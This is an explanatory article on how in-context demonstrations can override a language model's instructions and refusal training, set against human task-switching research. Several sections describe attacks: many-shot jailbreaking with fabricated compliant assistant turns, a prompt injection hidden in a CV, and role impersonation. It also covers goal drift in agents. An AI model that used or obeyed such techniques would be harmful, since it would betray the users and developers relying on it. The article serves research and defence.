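# How in-context examples can displace a language model's instructions and safety training

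## How instructions, examples and training each tell a model what to do

A language model is a program that continues text. Three things guide the chatbots and software agents that companies build on such models: instructions from people, examples in the conversation so far of how the assistant has behaved, and habits from training, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. These usually call for the same behavior. When they conflict and there are enough examples, the model often follows the examples, for reasons researchers disagree about. It may stop following an instruction that is still in its input, or answer a request that its training would normally lead it to refuse.

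*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests a very simple version of the conflict. A user tells the assistant to answer every question in the conversation with "USA", then asks a factual question. The assistant answers "EU". The user asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the assistant answers "EU" again. The experimenters wrote these answers, but after some number of such exchanges the model has to answer a new question itself. The task is trivial and the instruction still applies, yet across thirteen models, the average share of replies that obeyed the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% on this and four similar tasks.

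### What the model receives

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

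When the replies are as short as "USA" and "EU", the conflict can be described by the probability of each reply given all the preceding text. Each question with the answer "EU" is a demonstration, also called a shot, and tends to raise the probability of "EU" and lower that of "USA". The crossover point is the number of contrary demonstrations at which the two probabilities are equal.

A language model receives a chat as one sequence. According to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*, software writes the messages out one after another, with special tokens to mark where each begins and whose it is. System text contains the application builder's standing instructions, and user text comes from the person typing. Assistant text is the model's side of the conversation, and tool text is whatever a search, a web page or a file has returned. OpenAI's (2025) format guide for its gpt-oss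 models puts the builder's instructions in a separate "developer" role and ranks the five roles for cases of conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool.

Hugging Face warns that without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. But a model has to learn to treat text after a "tool" marker differently from text after a "user" marker, because the markers are tokens like any others and nothing in its architecture forces the distinction.

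The software also resends the conversation at every turn, because the model keeps no record of it. An experimenter or attacker can therefore insert answers that the model never gave. The resent conversation is usually incomplete. OpenAI advises developers to drop a model's earlier reasoning once it has given its final answer, so later turns include the answers without the reasoning behind them.

### What happens inside

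Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. These numbers are called activations, and they depend on the prompt. Training sets a separate group of numbers, the weights, which stay the same throughout a conversation.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head scores the earlier positions, blends their information in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the activations at its own position. When the model is about to answer the last question in the USA/EU conversation, its heads can use information from the word "USA" in the instruction and from every "EU" since. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one type,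 the induction head, in 34 transformers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. In this conversation, "EU" has followed the start of every earlier assistant turn, so an induction head would make "EU" more likely again.

Since the weights do not change, the planted answers can only act through the activations. A change in a model's behaviour in response to material in its prompt, with no change to its weights, is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers measure it in two ways. Some measure how well a model does a particular task after a few demonstrations. Others measure how much better it predicts text as the text goes on, for instance by comparing its error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. "Learning" may be too strong a word in either case, because researchers dispute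 whether the model acquires an ability from its prompt or only locates one it already had. The USA/EU conversation requires no new ability, since any of the thirteen models can write "EU", and the demonstrations only affect which of two easy things the model does.

### What training contributes

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model on a huge body of text, adjusting its weights to make the token that came next more probable. This makes the model very good at continuing patterns. If forty questions in a row in a document have the answer "EU", the forty-first probably does too.

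Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers train it on conversations laid out as messages, and then usually on judgements about which of several replies is better. The model learns much of its tendency to give instructions special weight at this stage. A model that has only been pretrained treats the user's sentence about "USA" as more text to continue, and that sentence competes with all the text after it to influence the output. So the USA/EU conflict is partly between pretraining, which taught the model to continue the patterns in the prompt, and post-training, which taught it to follow the instruction there.

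A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help. Some companies put separate filters around their models, but the model itself generates a refusal the same way as any other reply, one token at a time. Post-training has made the words of a refusal likely after a harmful request, but the model can still produce a different reply if something in the prompt makes that reply likelier. Unlike in the USA/EU case, the prompt need not contain any instruction to refuse, because the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights.

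### Three settings for the same conflict

What the examples override, and who writes them, varies by setting. In a many-shot jailbreak, the user supplies examples that override the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023 and early 2024 with prompts containing hundreds of demonstrations in which an assistant complies with such requests. With only a handful of demonstrations, the model still refused, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Harmful answers became more common as the number rose towards 256. Anthropic treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning because performance on harmless tasks improved along the same kind of curve as demonstrations were added.

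In prompt injection, a stranger supplies text that usually targets an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter may never see that line, but the model receives it in the same sequence as the recruiter's request. Developers largely solved a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that they can do the same for language models, because for a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

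Definitions of prompt injection differ. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts any text that impersonates a more privileged role, including a chat user's fake record of the assistant already complying. By that definition, a many-shot jailbreak can be a prompt injection. A narrower definition, which covers only text from an untrusted source such as a web page, is more useful for asking whether the source makes a difference.

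Even without an attacker, a model's own earlier outputs can draw it away from an instruction or the right answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the assistant had made a mistake and the user had not corrected it. Models tended to repeat the mistake, and performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repetitions in the conversation rose from one to five. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for a related effect, in which a model that has made errors earlier in a long task becomes more likely to make further ones. For agents, which act through tools over many steps, the usual term is goal drift, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define in *Technical Report* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time.

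This category has no sharp boundary. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the record of a simulation in which a weaker agent had already drifted from its goal. Many of the newer models continued to drift, although they kept to the goal when they started from scratch. The record appeared where a model's own past actions would, but another model had produced it. The USA/EU conversation is similar, except that experimenters produced it.

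### Commands and demonstrations

The line in the CV is an injected command, which states what the model should do. Stating it once is often enough, but it works only if the model treats it as coming from someone entitled to give orders. An injected demonstration instead shows an assistant behaving in a certain way. One instance may do very little, but the effect builds up with repetition. Ye and colleagues list an example of each (web pages with made-up user commands, and chat messages with a made-up assistant history) and explain both by the model's confusion about roles. That explanation may be right but incomplete, because a model could correctly identify that a passage is not an order and still pick up the pattern in it.

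The distinction matters for defences, most of which rank instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes giving each instruction an authority level and having the model favour the higher one in a conflict. This rule directly addresses the hidden line in the CV, but it is much less clear how it would help against a row of "EU" answers. OpenAI ranks assistant text below user text, so the user's "USA" ought to prevail, yet the "EU" answers contain no instruction for it to outrank. They also appear in the assistant role, the only one whose marker, according to Ye and colleagues, effectively identifies text as the model's own output, to be trusted and continued.

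### Four explanations, and where they part

Two trials from Camassa and Shiller suggest that the failures may differ in kind. Both used Hermes-4 70B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one, the model was instructed to translate into Russian, but the demonstrations were in French. It reasoned that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and wanted French, and it answered in French. In the other, the USA/EU task, it worked out that the answer should be "USA" but wrote "EU".

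There are four main possible explanations for why examples can displace instructions. The first is that working through the examples keeps their task active, so it interferes with the instructed one, much as a task people have just left can affect their next one. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, call this effect context stickiness. The second is that the examples serve as evidence about what behaviour the conversation calls for, and this evidence can add up until it outweighs a single sentence of instruction. The third is that the model still represents the instruction correctly, but the instruction no longer guides its output, which in people is called goal neglect. The fourth is that models give too little weight to who is speaking, so a passage gets its authority from how it sounds rather than where it came from.

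More than one of these could be true at once. They do, however, lead to different expectations on four points.

One question is whether the position of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. If demonstrations are simply evidence, then in the simplest version of that idea, twenty of them should have the same effect in any order. If the problem is that a task is still active, the most recent demonstrations should have more effect, and putting some other task in between should weaken them. The basic USA/EU experiment cannot settle this, because every added demonstration strengthens the pattern and also pushes the instruction further back.

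Neutral filler text of the same length as the demonstrations puts the same distance between the instruction and the reply, but contains no pattern. If the filler does as much harm as the demonstrations, the more likely cause is that the instruction's effect fades with distance, which fits the third explanation best. If the filler does little harm, the cause is the pattern in the demonstrations.

The same demonstrations can appear as the assistant's own replies or inside a web page, and their source may also change their effect. A model that weighed evidence sensibly would give less weight to demonstrations in a web page, because they reveal little about what this user wants. If models barely keep track of roles, the style of the text should influence them much more than its role label.

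Researchers can test whether a displaced instruction is still represented inside the model by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. If a probe still finds "USA" when the model writes "EU", that would fit both the goal-neglect explanation and the idea that two tasks are active at once. It would count against the view that the evidence has changed the model's estimate of its task, at least if nothing else in the activations pointed to "EU". Even then, the result would need caution, because a probe can detect information that the model no longer uses to choose its words.

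## What experiments on people switching tasks have found

Two of the four explanations, a task that stays active and an instruction that stops guiding behaviour, come from experiments on people. In a typical task-switching experiment, a person does two easy tasks on the same material, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even and whether it is above or below five. Psychologists suppose that the person adopts a task set for each task, meaning the goals, rules and links between stimuli and responses that it needs. People are slower and make more errors when the task changes than when it repeats, and this difference is called the switch cost. It appeared in every main type of experiment covered in Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues' 2010 review, *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, including those in which people chose when to switch.

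Koch, Poljac and colleagues note in a 2018 review that the word "task" can refer to a single processing step or to the whole sequence the step belongs to. In nearly all the experiments, a task is one quick response to one stimulus.

### Two accounts of the switch cost

In 1927 Arthur Jersild had people work through lists of numbers. On some lists they either added 6 to every number or subtracted 3 from every number. On others they alternated between the two. People take longer over mixed lists of this kind, but switching may not be the reason, because they also have to keep two rules in mind instead of one.

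Allport, Styles and Hsieh (1994) showed people Stroop stimuli, which are colour words printed in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red, and had them alternate between reading the word and naming the ink colour. According to Kiesel and colleagues, switching to reading slowed people more than switching to naming the ink colour, even though reading is faster and far more practised.

To explain this, Allport and his co-authors proposed task-set inertia. The task set a person has just used stays active for a while, and the one they had to hold back stays suppressed. After a switch, the stimulus triggers responses from both sets, and it takes longer to settle on one. On this account, the switch cost is entirely an after-effect of the previous task and includes no time spent changing over.

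Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, argued instead that switching tasks requires active reconfiguration. They designed their experiment, now known as the alternating-runs procedure, to avoid the flaw in Jersild's. On each trial, a pair of characters such as G7 appeared in the next of four squares, going clockwise. People judged whether the digit was odd or even in the upper squares, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant in the lower ones, so the tasks ran in the order AABBAABB. Switch and repeat trials came from the same block, with the same rules to remember, and people always knew which task came next.

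Rogers and Monsell then varied the time between one response and the next stimulus. The switch cost fell as this interval grew to 0.6 seconds, which suggested that people were using the time to prepare. But a large cost remained even at 1.2 seconds. When the task stayed the same for four trials, this cost affected only the first. They concluded that people can complete part of the reconfiguration for a new task in advance, but the rest has to wait for the stimulus.

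Inertia has trouble explaining why the slowdown was limited to the first trial after a switch. If the old task set were simply fading, the second trial should have been somewhat slow as well. Inertia also has trouble explaining another of their results, that the slowdown shrank with longer intervals only when the interval stayed constant through a block, and not when it varied at random. Fading should happen in both cases.

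Later experiments separated fading from preparation by showing a cue before each stimulus to indicate the task. In this task-cueing procedure, described by Lee and Schumacher (2024), the experimenter can lengthen the time between cue and stimulus to give people longer to prepare. Lengthening the gap before the cue gives the old task set longer to fade but does not help people prepare, because they do not yet know which task is next. According to Kiesel and colleagues, both changes reduce the switch cost. In these experiments, where the task order is unpredictable, responses also keep getting faster over several repetitions of a task, which fits the inertia account better than the alternating-runs result does.

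Researchers at first tried to explain the whole switch cost either by carry-over from earlier tasks or by the time spent reconfiguring for the new one. By the time of Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003), the evidence pointed to a mixture of both.

### Why the remaining cost is disputed

Switching tasks still slows people down after long preparation, and each theory explains this differently. Rogers and Monsell attribute the remaining delay to the part of reconfiguration that has to wait for the stimulus, while supporters of inertia attribute it to interference that preparation never fully removes.

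A third possibility is that people can prepare completely but often fail to. If an unprepared switch slows a response by 200 milliseconds and a person fails to prepare for one switch in four, the average delay will be 50 milliseconds, even though no single response is delayed by that amount. Ritske De Jong showed in 2000 that when people had a long time to prepare, their response times looked like a mixture of fully prepared and completely unprepared trials.

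If this is right, better motivation should help, but Nieuwenhuis and Monsell found in 2002 that paying people for speed barely raised the share of prepared trials. Another group substantially reduced the remaining slowdown from switching, and sometimes eliminated it, by removing the cue from the screen after as little as 64 milliseconds. A separate experiment with brief cues still found a substantial slowdown. De Jong's analysis also treats repeat trials as fully prepared, which is probably wrong because people respond more slowly on repeat trials in a mixed block than in a block with only one task.

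Logan and Bundesen questioned whether the task-cueing procedure measures task switching at all. When the task repeats, the cue usually repeats too, and people recognise a repeated cue faster. Their model, which includes only cue recognition, predicted a switch cost of 46 milliseconds after 800 milliseconds of preparation, and the observed cost was 58 milliseconds. But when experimenters gave each task two cues, so that the cue could change while the task stayed the same, they usually still found that changing the task slowed people down. Cue repetition therefore explains some of the switch cost in this procedure, but not all of it.

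Researchers have not settled the dispute in favor of one account. More specific effects are better evidence than the size of the remaining switch cost for whether old tasks persist.

### Traces of the earlier task

One such effect is the asymmetry that Allport's group found with colour words. In *Bilingual language switching in naming*, Meuter and Allport (1999) looked for it in bilingual people, who named numerals in their first or second language in an unpredictable order. Switching into the first language slowed naming more than switching into the second. They proposed that speaking a weaker language requires strongly suppressing the dominant one, and that this suppression outlasts the trial. The weaker language needs much less suppression, so it is easier to return to.

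Later bilingual experiments have not always reproduced the asymmetry, as Bobb and Wodniecka (2013) point out in *Language switching in picture naming*. Yeung and Monsell (2003), in *Switching between tasks of unequal familiarity*, first replicated it and then reversed it by reducing the interference between the tasks. In one experiment they made the word appear later than the colour, and in two others they gave the tasks different sets of responses. The stronger task still interfered with the weaker one, but switching to the weaker task now slowed people more than switching to the stronger one.

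Their model explains both patterns without suppression. Doing a task leaves its task set more active for a short time, and this boost makes more difference to a weak task, which starts from a lower level. When a person returns to the strong task, the weak task's set is therefore unusually active and interferes. The amount of interference depends on how much the two tasks compete for the same responses. An asymmetry is therefore evidence that an earlier task persists, but an earlier task may still persist when there is no asymmetry.

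An experiment needs three tasks to show that people also suppress old tasks. Mayr and Keele (2000) displayed rectangles that differed in colour, orientation and movement, and asked people to find the odd one out on whichever of these was relevant. They compared the task sequences ABA and CBA. Both end with a switch from B to A, but in ABA the person did task A more recently. People were slower on ABA, whereas they should have been faster if recent use only left a task more active. Mayr and Keele called this backward inhibition, meaning that a person who leaves a task suppresses it for long enough to hinder a quick return.

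*Task switching and task alternation* proposes that this suppression helps explain the switch cost that remains after preparation. Kiesel and colleagues are more cautious because the two effects often behave differently. For instance, extra preparation time usually reduces the ordinary switch cost, but in most experiments it does not change backward inhibition.

Particular stimuli can also bring back a task. Waszak, Hommel and Allport (2003), in *Task-switching and long-term priming*, had people switch between naming a picture and reading a word printed on it. The slowdown after switching to reading grew with the number of times that word had earlier been a distractor during picture naming. Over five experiments, they concluded that much of the slowdown does not come from a control process that sets up the next task. Seeing the word again seems to retrieve the task it went with before. Such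 links don't explain all of the slowdown, since another experiment found that it was equally large whether stimuli repeated many times or were new on every trial.

Switch costs are also much smaller for a pair such as G#, which permits only the letter task, than for G7, which permits both. Even when the letter and digit in a pair call for the same key, people respond more slowly to it than to a pair like G#. Conflict between keys cannot explain this delay, so the digit presumably evokes the digit task as a whole.

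The switch cost also depends on whether the person carried out the earlier task. In some experiments, people get a signal to withhold their response. Kiesel and colleagues report that the switch cost disappears after such a trial, even if the person had already chosen a response. When people do the wrong task by accident and notice it, they are then quicker to switch to that task than to repeat the one they were supposed to be doing, so in that case the task they performed carries over rather than the one they were told to perform.

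Yeung and colleagues (2006) found more direct evidence using brain imaging. People switched between tasks involving faces and words, which activate distinct brain regions. Activity in the regions for the competing task predicted the size of the switch cost.

### Knowing a rule and not following it

People can also fail to follow an instruction when they have not just switched tasks. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) gave the name "goal neglect" to cases where people disregard a requirement they have understood. Doctors had already seen this in patients with frontal lobe damage, but it also occurs in healthy people.

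The standard test is letter monitoring. *Inattention and task switching performance* describes a test based on the 1996 version. Thirteen pairs of letters or digits appear in turn, with one character on each side of a central dot. Each pair is shown for 200 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond gap. The person is told at the start which side to watch, and reads aloud the letters on that side while ignoring the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears in the centre. A plus means the person should watch the right side for the last three pairs, and a minus means the left. Some people do not act on this sign at all. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes them as able to state the rule but making no attempt to follow it.

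Neglect is closely related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured both in 88 people aged 19 to 65. Participants learned two tasks with five rules each, and the experimenters questioned and corrected them until they could state every rule. They still got only 56% of trials right on average. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person followed it on fewer than a quarter of the relevant trials. By this admittedly arbitrary standard, people neglected 28% of rules, and in 65% of those cases they could describe the rule correctly afterwards.

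Simple forgetting may explain the other 35% of cases, but it does not explain the link with intelligence. The correlation between rule-following and fluid intelligence was 0.57, and it did not change when the researchers excluded every rule that a person failed to describe at the end. The correlations for ordinary tests of short-term memory, such as repeating a string of digits, were lower, from 0.35 to 0.45, though for one of the four tests the difference could have been due to chance.

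Extra instructions can make people neglect a rule even when those instructions don't apply. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Duncan's group in which participants saw pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in colour or form but not both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing. Half of them had also learned to add the digits when there were no shapes, but the experimenters told them that the main part of the test would have no such trials. They were still much more likely than the others to neglect a rule, most often by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form. Both groups did the same task, so the cause must have been the extra instruction and not a greater workload during the test.

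Duncan's group took this to mean that all the instructions for a task share a limited store, in which some rules end up only weakly represented. Bhandari and Duncan then taught 32 people tasks made up of two separate parts. Extra rules in one part increased neglect of other rules in that part but had no effect on rules in the other, so neglect did not depend simply on the total number of rules. Neglect appeared within the first few trials and then stayed stable. In this experiment, then, people failed to turn a rule into behaviour when they first tried to use it, rather than following it at first and gradually letting it slip.

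Neglect and persistence are sometimes hard to tell apart. Young children who have sorted cards by one feature, and are then told to sort by another, often know the new rule but keep using the old one. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* discusses a similar failure in patients with frontal lobe damage. The patients worked out the rule by which a blue circle moved from card to card, and then saw four cards on which a red circle followed a different rule. The experimenters told them that the red cards were irrelevant and that the blue circle would carry on as before. The next blue card fitted both rules, and some patients continued with the red rule they had just used, despite the instruction.

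### How a weak task can beat a strong habit

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small neural network that simulates the Stroop task and shows how an instruction and a habit might compete. In this task, people take longer to name the ink color of the word GREEN printed in red than that of a row of red Xs, but the ink color has no effect when they read the word.

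Cohen and his co-authors argued that words interfere with naming ink colours because practice has made reading the stronger process. Reading finishing first does not explain the interference, because the colour does not interfere with reading even when it is shown as much as 400 milliseconds before the word. They cited an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar in which people learned to call shapes by colour names. After one day, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes' names did not interfere with naming the ink. After twenty days it was the other way round.

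The network has one pathway for ink colour and one for words, each leading through intermediate units to the same two responses, "red" and "green". Practice makes the connections in the word pathway stronger. Two other units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word". They only make one pathway more responsive than the other, and carry no information about the answer.

They can do this because of the way a unit converts its total input, x, into activation:

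activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This curve is steep around x = 0 and almost flat when x is very negative. At rest, an intermediate unit has a base input of about −4, so a stimulus has little effect on it. Switching on a task unit raises the base input of the intermediate units in its pathway to 0, where the same stimulus has a large effect.

A simplified version with one intermediate unit per pathway shows the result. In this example, red ink adds 2 to the colour unit's input, and the word GREEN adds 3 to the word unit's input. The connections to the responses have strengths of 1.5 for colour and 3 for words. (These four numbers are invented, but the curve and the base inputs are the model's.) With the colour task on, the colour unit's input is 0 + 2 = 2 and its activation is 0.88, so "red" receives 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32 in support. The word unit's input is −4 + 3 = −1 and its activation is 0.27,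 so "green" receives 0.27 × 3 = 0.81. The instructed answer, "red", therefore wins even though the colour pathway is weaker.

| Active task unit | Base input, colour / word | Support for "red" | Support for "green" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | 0 / −4 | 1.32 | 0.81 | "red" |
| Name the colour, at half strength | −2 / −4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | "green" |
| None | −4 / −4 | 0.18 | 0.81 | "green" |
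| Read the word | −4 / 0 | 0.18 | 2.86 | "green" |
| Name the colour, with reading still partly active | 0 / −3 | 1.32 | 1.50 | "green" |

In the first row, "red" wins by 0.51. If a row of Xs replaced the word, "red" would win by 1.27. The full model responds faster when the margin is larger, so a conflicting word slows colour naming without necessarily causing an error. When the task is reading, the ink colour has little effect.

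The second and last rows go beyond the Stroop effect. In the second, the instruction is present but too weak. Inspecting the task units would show only the right task active, yet the response is wrong, much as in goal neglect. In the last row, the instruction has its full strength, but activity left over from reading has raised the base input of the word pathway from −4 to −3. This is close to task-set inertia. A smaller leftover, with a base input of −3.5, would leave "red" ahead by just 0.19. The response would then be correct but slow, which is an ordinary switch cost.

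Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart from the answer alone. The experimenter would have to strengthen the instruction, change what came before it, or measure the two pathways directly.

### Signatures to look for in any system

If an earlier task persists and interferes, some or all of these effects should appear:

- Performance is worst just after the task changes and recovers as the new task repeats.
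- A longer gap since the old task reduces the interference, even with no more opportunity to prepare for the new one.
- Advance notice of the new task reduces the interference but often does not remove it.
- Interference is greatest when the same stimulus fits both tasks and the two call for different responses.
- Returning to a strong task after a weak one costs more than the reverse, at least when the tasks compete for the same responses.
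- A stimulus that went with the old task brings back more interference than a new one.
- Carrying out the old task leaves more interference than merely preparing for it.
- Internal activity belonging to the old task predicts the size of the cost.

Slower performance on ABA than on CBA would be a sign of suppression, and leftover activation alone would predict the opposite.

Goal neglect has a different set:

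- The system can state the instruction correctly at the time it fails to follow it.
- The failure occurs even when no other task came just before.
- Adding rules to the same part of the task makes the failure more common, even if those rules never apply.
- The failure is there from the first few attempts, and does not develop slowly over a long run of correct ones.
- Strengthening the internal representation of the instruction restores the correct behaviour, with no change to the competing habit.

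## The view that earlier examples keep a competing task active

On this view, a model that has read forty questions with the answer "EU" is still set up for the "EU" task when it reads the forty-first, and that task competes with the one the user asked for. The conflict can arise even if nobody intends it or gives contradictory instructions. For example, if someone has a model label a few film reviews as positive or negative and then asks it an algebra question, the reviews should still interfere with the algebra.

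If the view is right, recent examples should affect the model more than older ones. A new instruction alone should not fully restore performance, and the model should also need examples of the new task. How much performance drops after a switch should depend on the direction of the switch, as it often does in people.

### What "active" can mean in a transformer

A person's task set fades with time, but nothing in a transformer does. Later text doesn't change the activations at earlier positions in the prompt, so those at the third "EU" are the same whether one more question follows or four hundred. A day's pause between two messages has no effect unless the software writes the time into the prompt. The model can also attend to the original instruction whenever it produces a token.

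New examples can reduce the weight that old ones get at the position where the model is about to answer, because an attention head's weights over earlier positions add up to one. Inertia in a transformer would then mean that the model answers from a blend of the two tasks, and that the old task's share falls only as new examples arrive.

Such a blend could weight the examples in at least two ways. If all examples count equally, ten old examples followed by ten new ones leave the old task with half the weight. If instead each example counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it (an invented figure), the old task's share after ten new examples is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, however many old examples there were. Only the second weighting resembles inertia, because in the first the order of the examples makes no difference and the "active" task is the one with the most examples.

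### A test with two kinds of function

Rød and colleagues looked for context stickiness in small transformers that they trained from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each example gives the model two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a result, y, which follows one of two rules:

linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

The coefficients w₁ and w₂ changed with every sequence, so the model had to infer them from the examples. In the main test, it received 0 to 20 linear examples, then 0 to 20 quadratic ones, before predicting y for a new quadratic case. The experimenters ran 1,000 batches for each combination of example counts, then repeated the test with the linear and quadratic tasks swapped.

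They also compared three training curricula. The sequential one used only linear functions for the first half of training and only quadratic functions for the second. The mixed one began the same way but used both kinds in the second half, and the random one used both throughout. None of the curricula changed the rule partway through a sequence.

With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always zero, as expected, since two examples are enough to solve for two unknown coefficients. A system that detected the change of rule could ignore the linear examples and recover after two quadratic ones, but the transformers did not. Under every curriculum, adding linear examples increased the error. Adding quadratic examples reduced it, and the first few helped most. The sequentially trained model recovered fastest. The randomly trained model recovered least, and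 extra quadratic examples barely helped it after a long run of linear ones.

This is clear interference, but a much simpler process would produce a similar pattern. Imagine a program that ignores order and fits one quadratic rule to all the examples by least squares, the standard way of fitting a formula to data. The linear examples contain no information about the quadratic rule, because reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ reverses y but leaves the squares unchanged. They only pull the fitted coefficients towards zero. If there are *a* linear and *b* quadratic examples, and both numbers are large enough for chance variation to be small, the average squared error is close to

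2 × (a / (a + b))²

With *a* fixed at 10, this formula gives an error of 2 with no quadratic examples, 0.5 with ten and 0.22 with twenty. The first ten remove 1.5 and the next ten only 0.28, so returns diminish even though the program has no active task and ignores the order of the examples. Rød and colleagues leave a comparison with regression formulas to future work. Their models' training also never included a change of rule, so it had not rewarded them for discarding early examples.

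The same pull towards zero may explain an unexpected benefit from the competing task. When the sequentially trained model had very few quadratic examples, putting a few linear ones first sometimes improved its predictions. Rød and colleagues believe that the linear examples steered it towards quadratic functions with smaller coefficients, which could be a safer guess with so few examples.

The direction of the switch made a large difference only under the sequential curriculum, where the model did much better after switching to quadratic functions than after switching to linear ones. Rød and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training damages what a model learned earlier. Such forgetting happens in the weights during training, so it is not an effect of the prompt. The difference is also the reverse of the usual pattern in people, whose performance tends to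 suffer more when they return to the stronger task.

The experiment does not show whether recent examples influence the model more, because the final question always matched the most recent ones. Testing this would require giving the model quadratic examples, then linear ones, then a quadratic question.

### Switching tasks in a conversation

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, ran what they believe was the first formal study of task switches in chat models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B six turns of one task, with the correct answers filled in, followed by a question from another task. They compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on the same questions asked without the history.

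After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by between 8% and 23%, although for GPT-3.5 the margin of error was larger than the drop. But six film reviews raised Mistral's algebra score by 12%. When the new task was judging film reviews, eleven of the twelve task switches changed accuracy by less than 3%. The average length of the earlier answers did not predict how much accuracy fell, and the difference between the two tasks was only a weak predictor.

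Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the history moved a model away from the answer it would have given without one. If that answer is r, their sensitivity score is the average of

log [ P(r | question) / P(r | history, question) ]

Llama scored 3.37 when it moved from algebra to film reviews, so the history made its original reply about 29 times less likely. Yet its accuracy fell by only 5%, so much of the lost probability probably went to other wordings of the same judgement. Llama scored far higher, 31.51, when the history and the question were both algebra. A high score therefore shows that the history influenced the model, but not that two tasks were competing.

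Newer models show larger effects when the task switches from text to images. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) tested four models on three text tasks and three image tasks. After five examples of a text task, scores on an image task were 19% to 43% lower than after five examples of that same image task. When the switch was from images to text, scores were only 1% to 8% lower.

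The baseline is a history of relevant examples, so the drop includes the loss of their help as well as any harm from irrelevant ones. Relevant examples can help a lot when a question calls for a one-word answer, because they show the expected format. When image questions followed maths questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average answer grew from 1.69 words to 3.69. A reply like "Yes, the leaves are large" can be marked wrong when the expected answer is "yes". The maths questions were multiple choice, so they probably didn't cause the longer answers. The model may just have reverted to its usual way of answering users. Kawarada and colleagues could have separated lost help from interference by adding a condition with no history.

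A model might also use old material because it has not noticed that the subject has changed. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined pieces of unrelated conversations and asked ten models at each user turn whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. When the topic changed, the correct answer was that no earlier turn was relevant. On factual question-and-answer conversations, Llama 3.1 8B listed at least one old turn at 88% of the changes, while GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 almost never did. In casual chats, GPT-4o-mini listed old turns at every change, although it was fairly good at detecting the changes.

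This seems similar to a person knowing that the task has changed but still having the old one in mind. However, Sinha and colleagues measured only which turns the models listed. They did not measure whether those turns made the models' answers worse.

### When the examples are the model's own behaviour

In a long conversation, most of the earlier examples are the model's own replies. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether three kinds of behaviour persist from one reply to the next: giving false answers, refusing, and sycophancy, which in their tests meant giving way to how confident or unsure the user sounded. They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each state depends on the state before it. For each behaviour, they added two probabilities:

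P(present now | present last time) + P(absent now | absent last time)

The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference, because the behaviour then has the same probability p either way and p + (1 − p) = 1. The sum is 2 if the model never changes its behaviour. The average across three open models was 1.31. Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, at just under 1.6, and false answers were the least persistent, at about 1.12.

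Much of this persistence may come from the order of the questions. The experimenters had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one even if it cannot see the first. When they shuffled the questions, the average sum fell to 1.06. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B compared the same questions after a reply with the behaviour and after one without it, and the sums were between 1.03 and 1.20. History still had an effect, but a much weaker one than the main result suggests.

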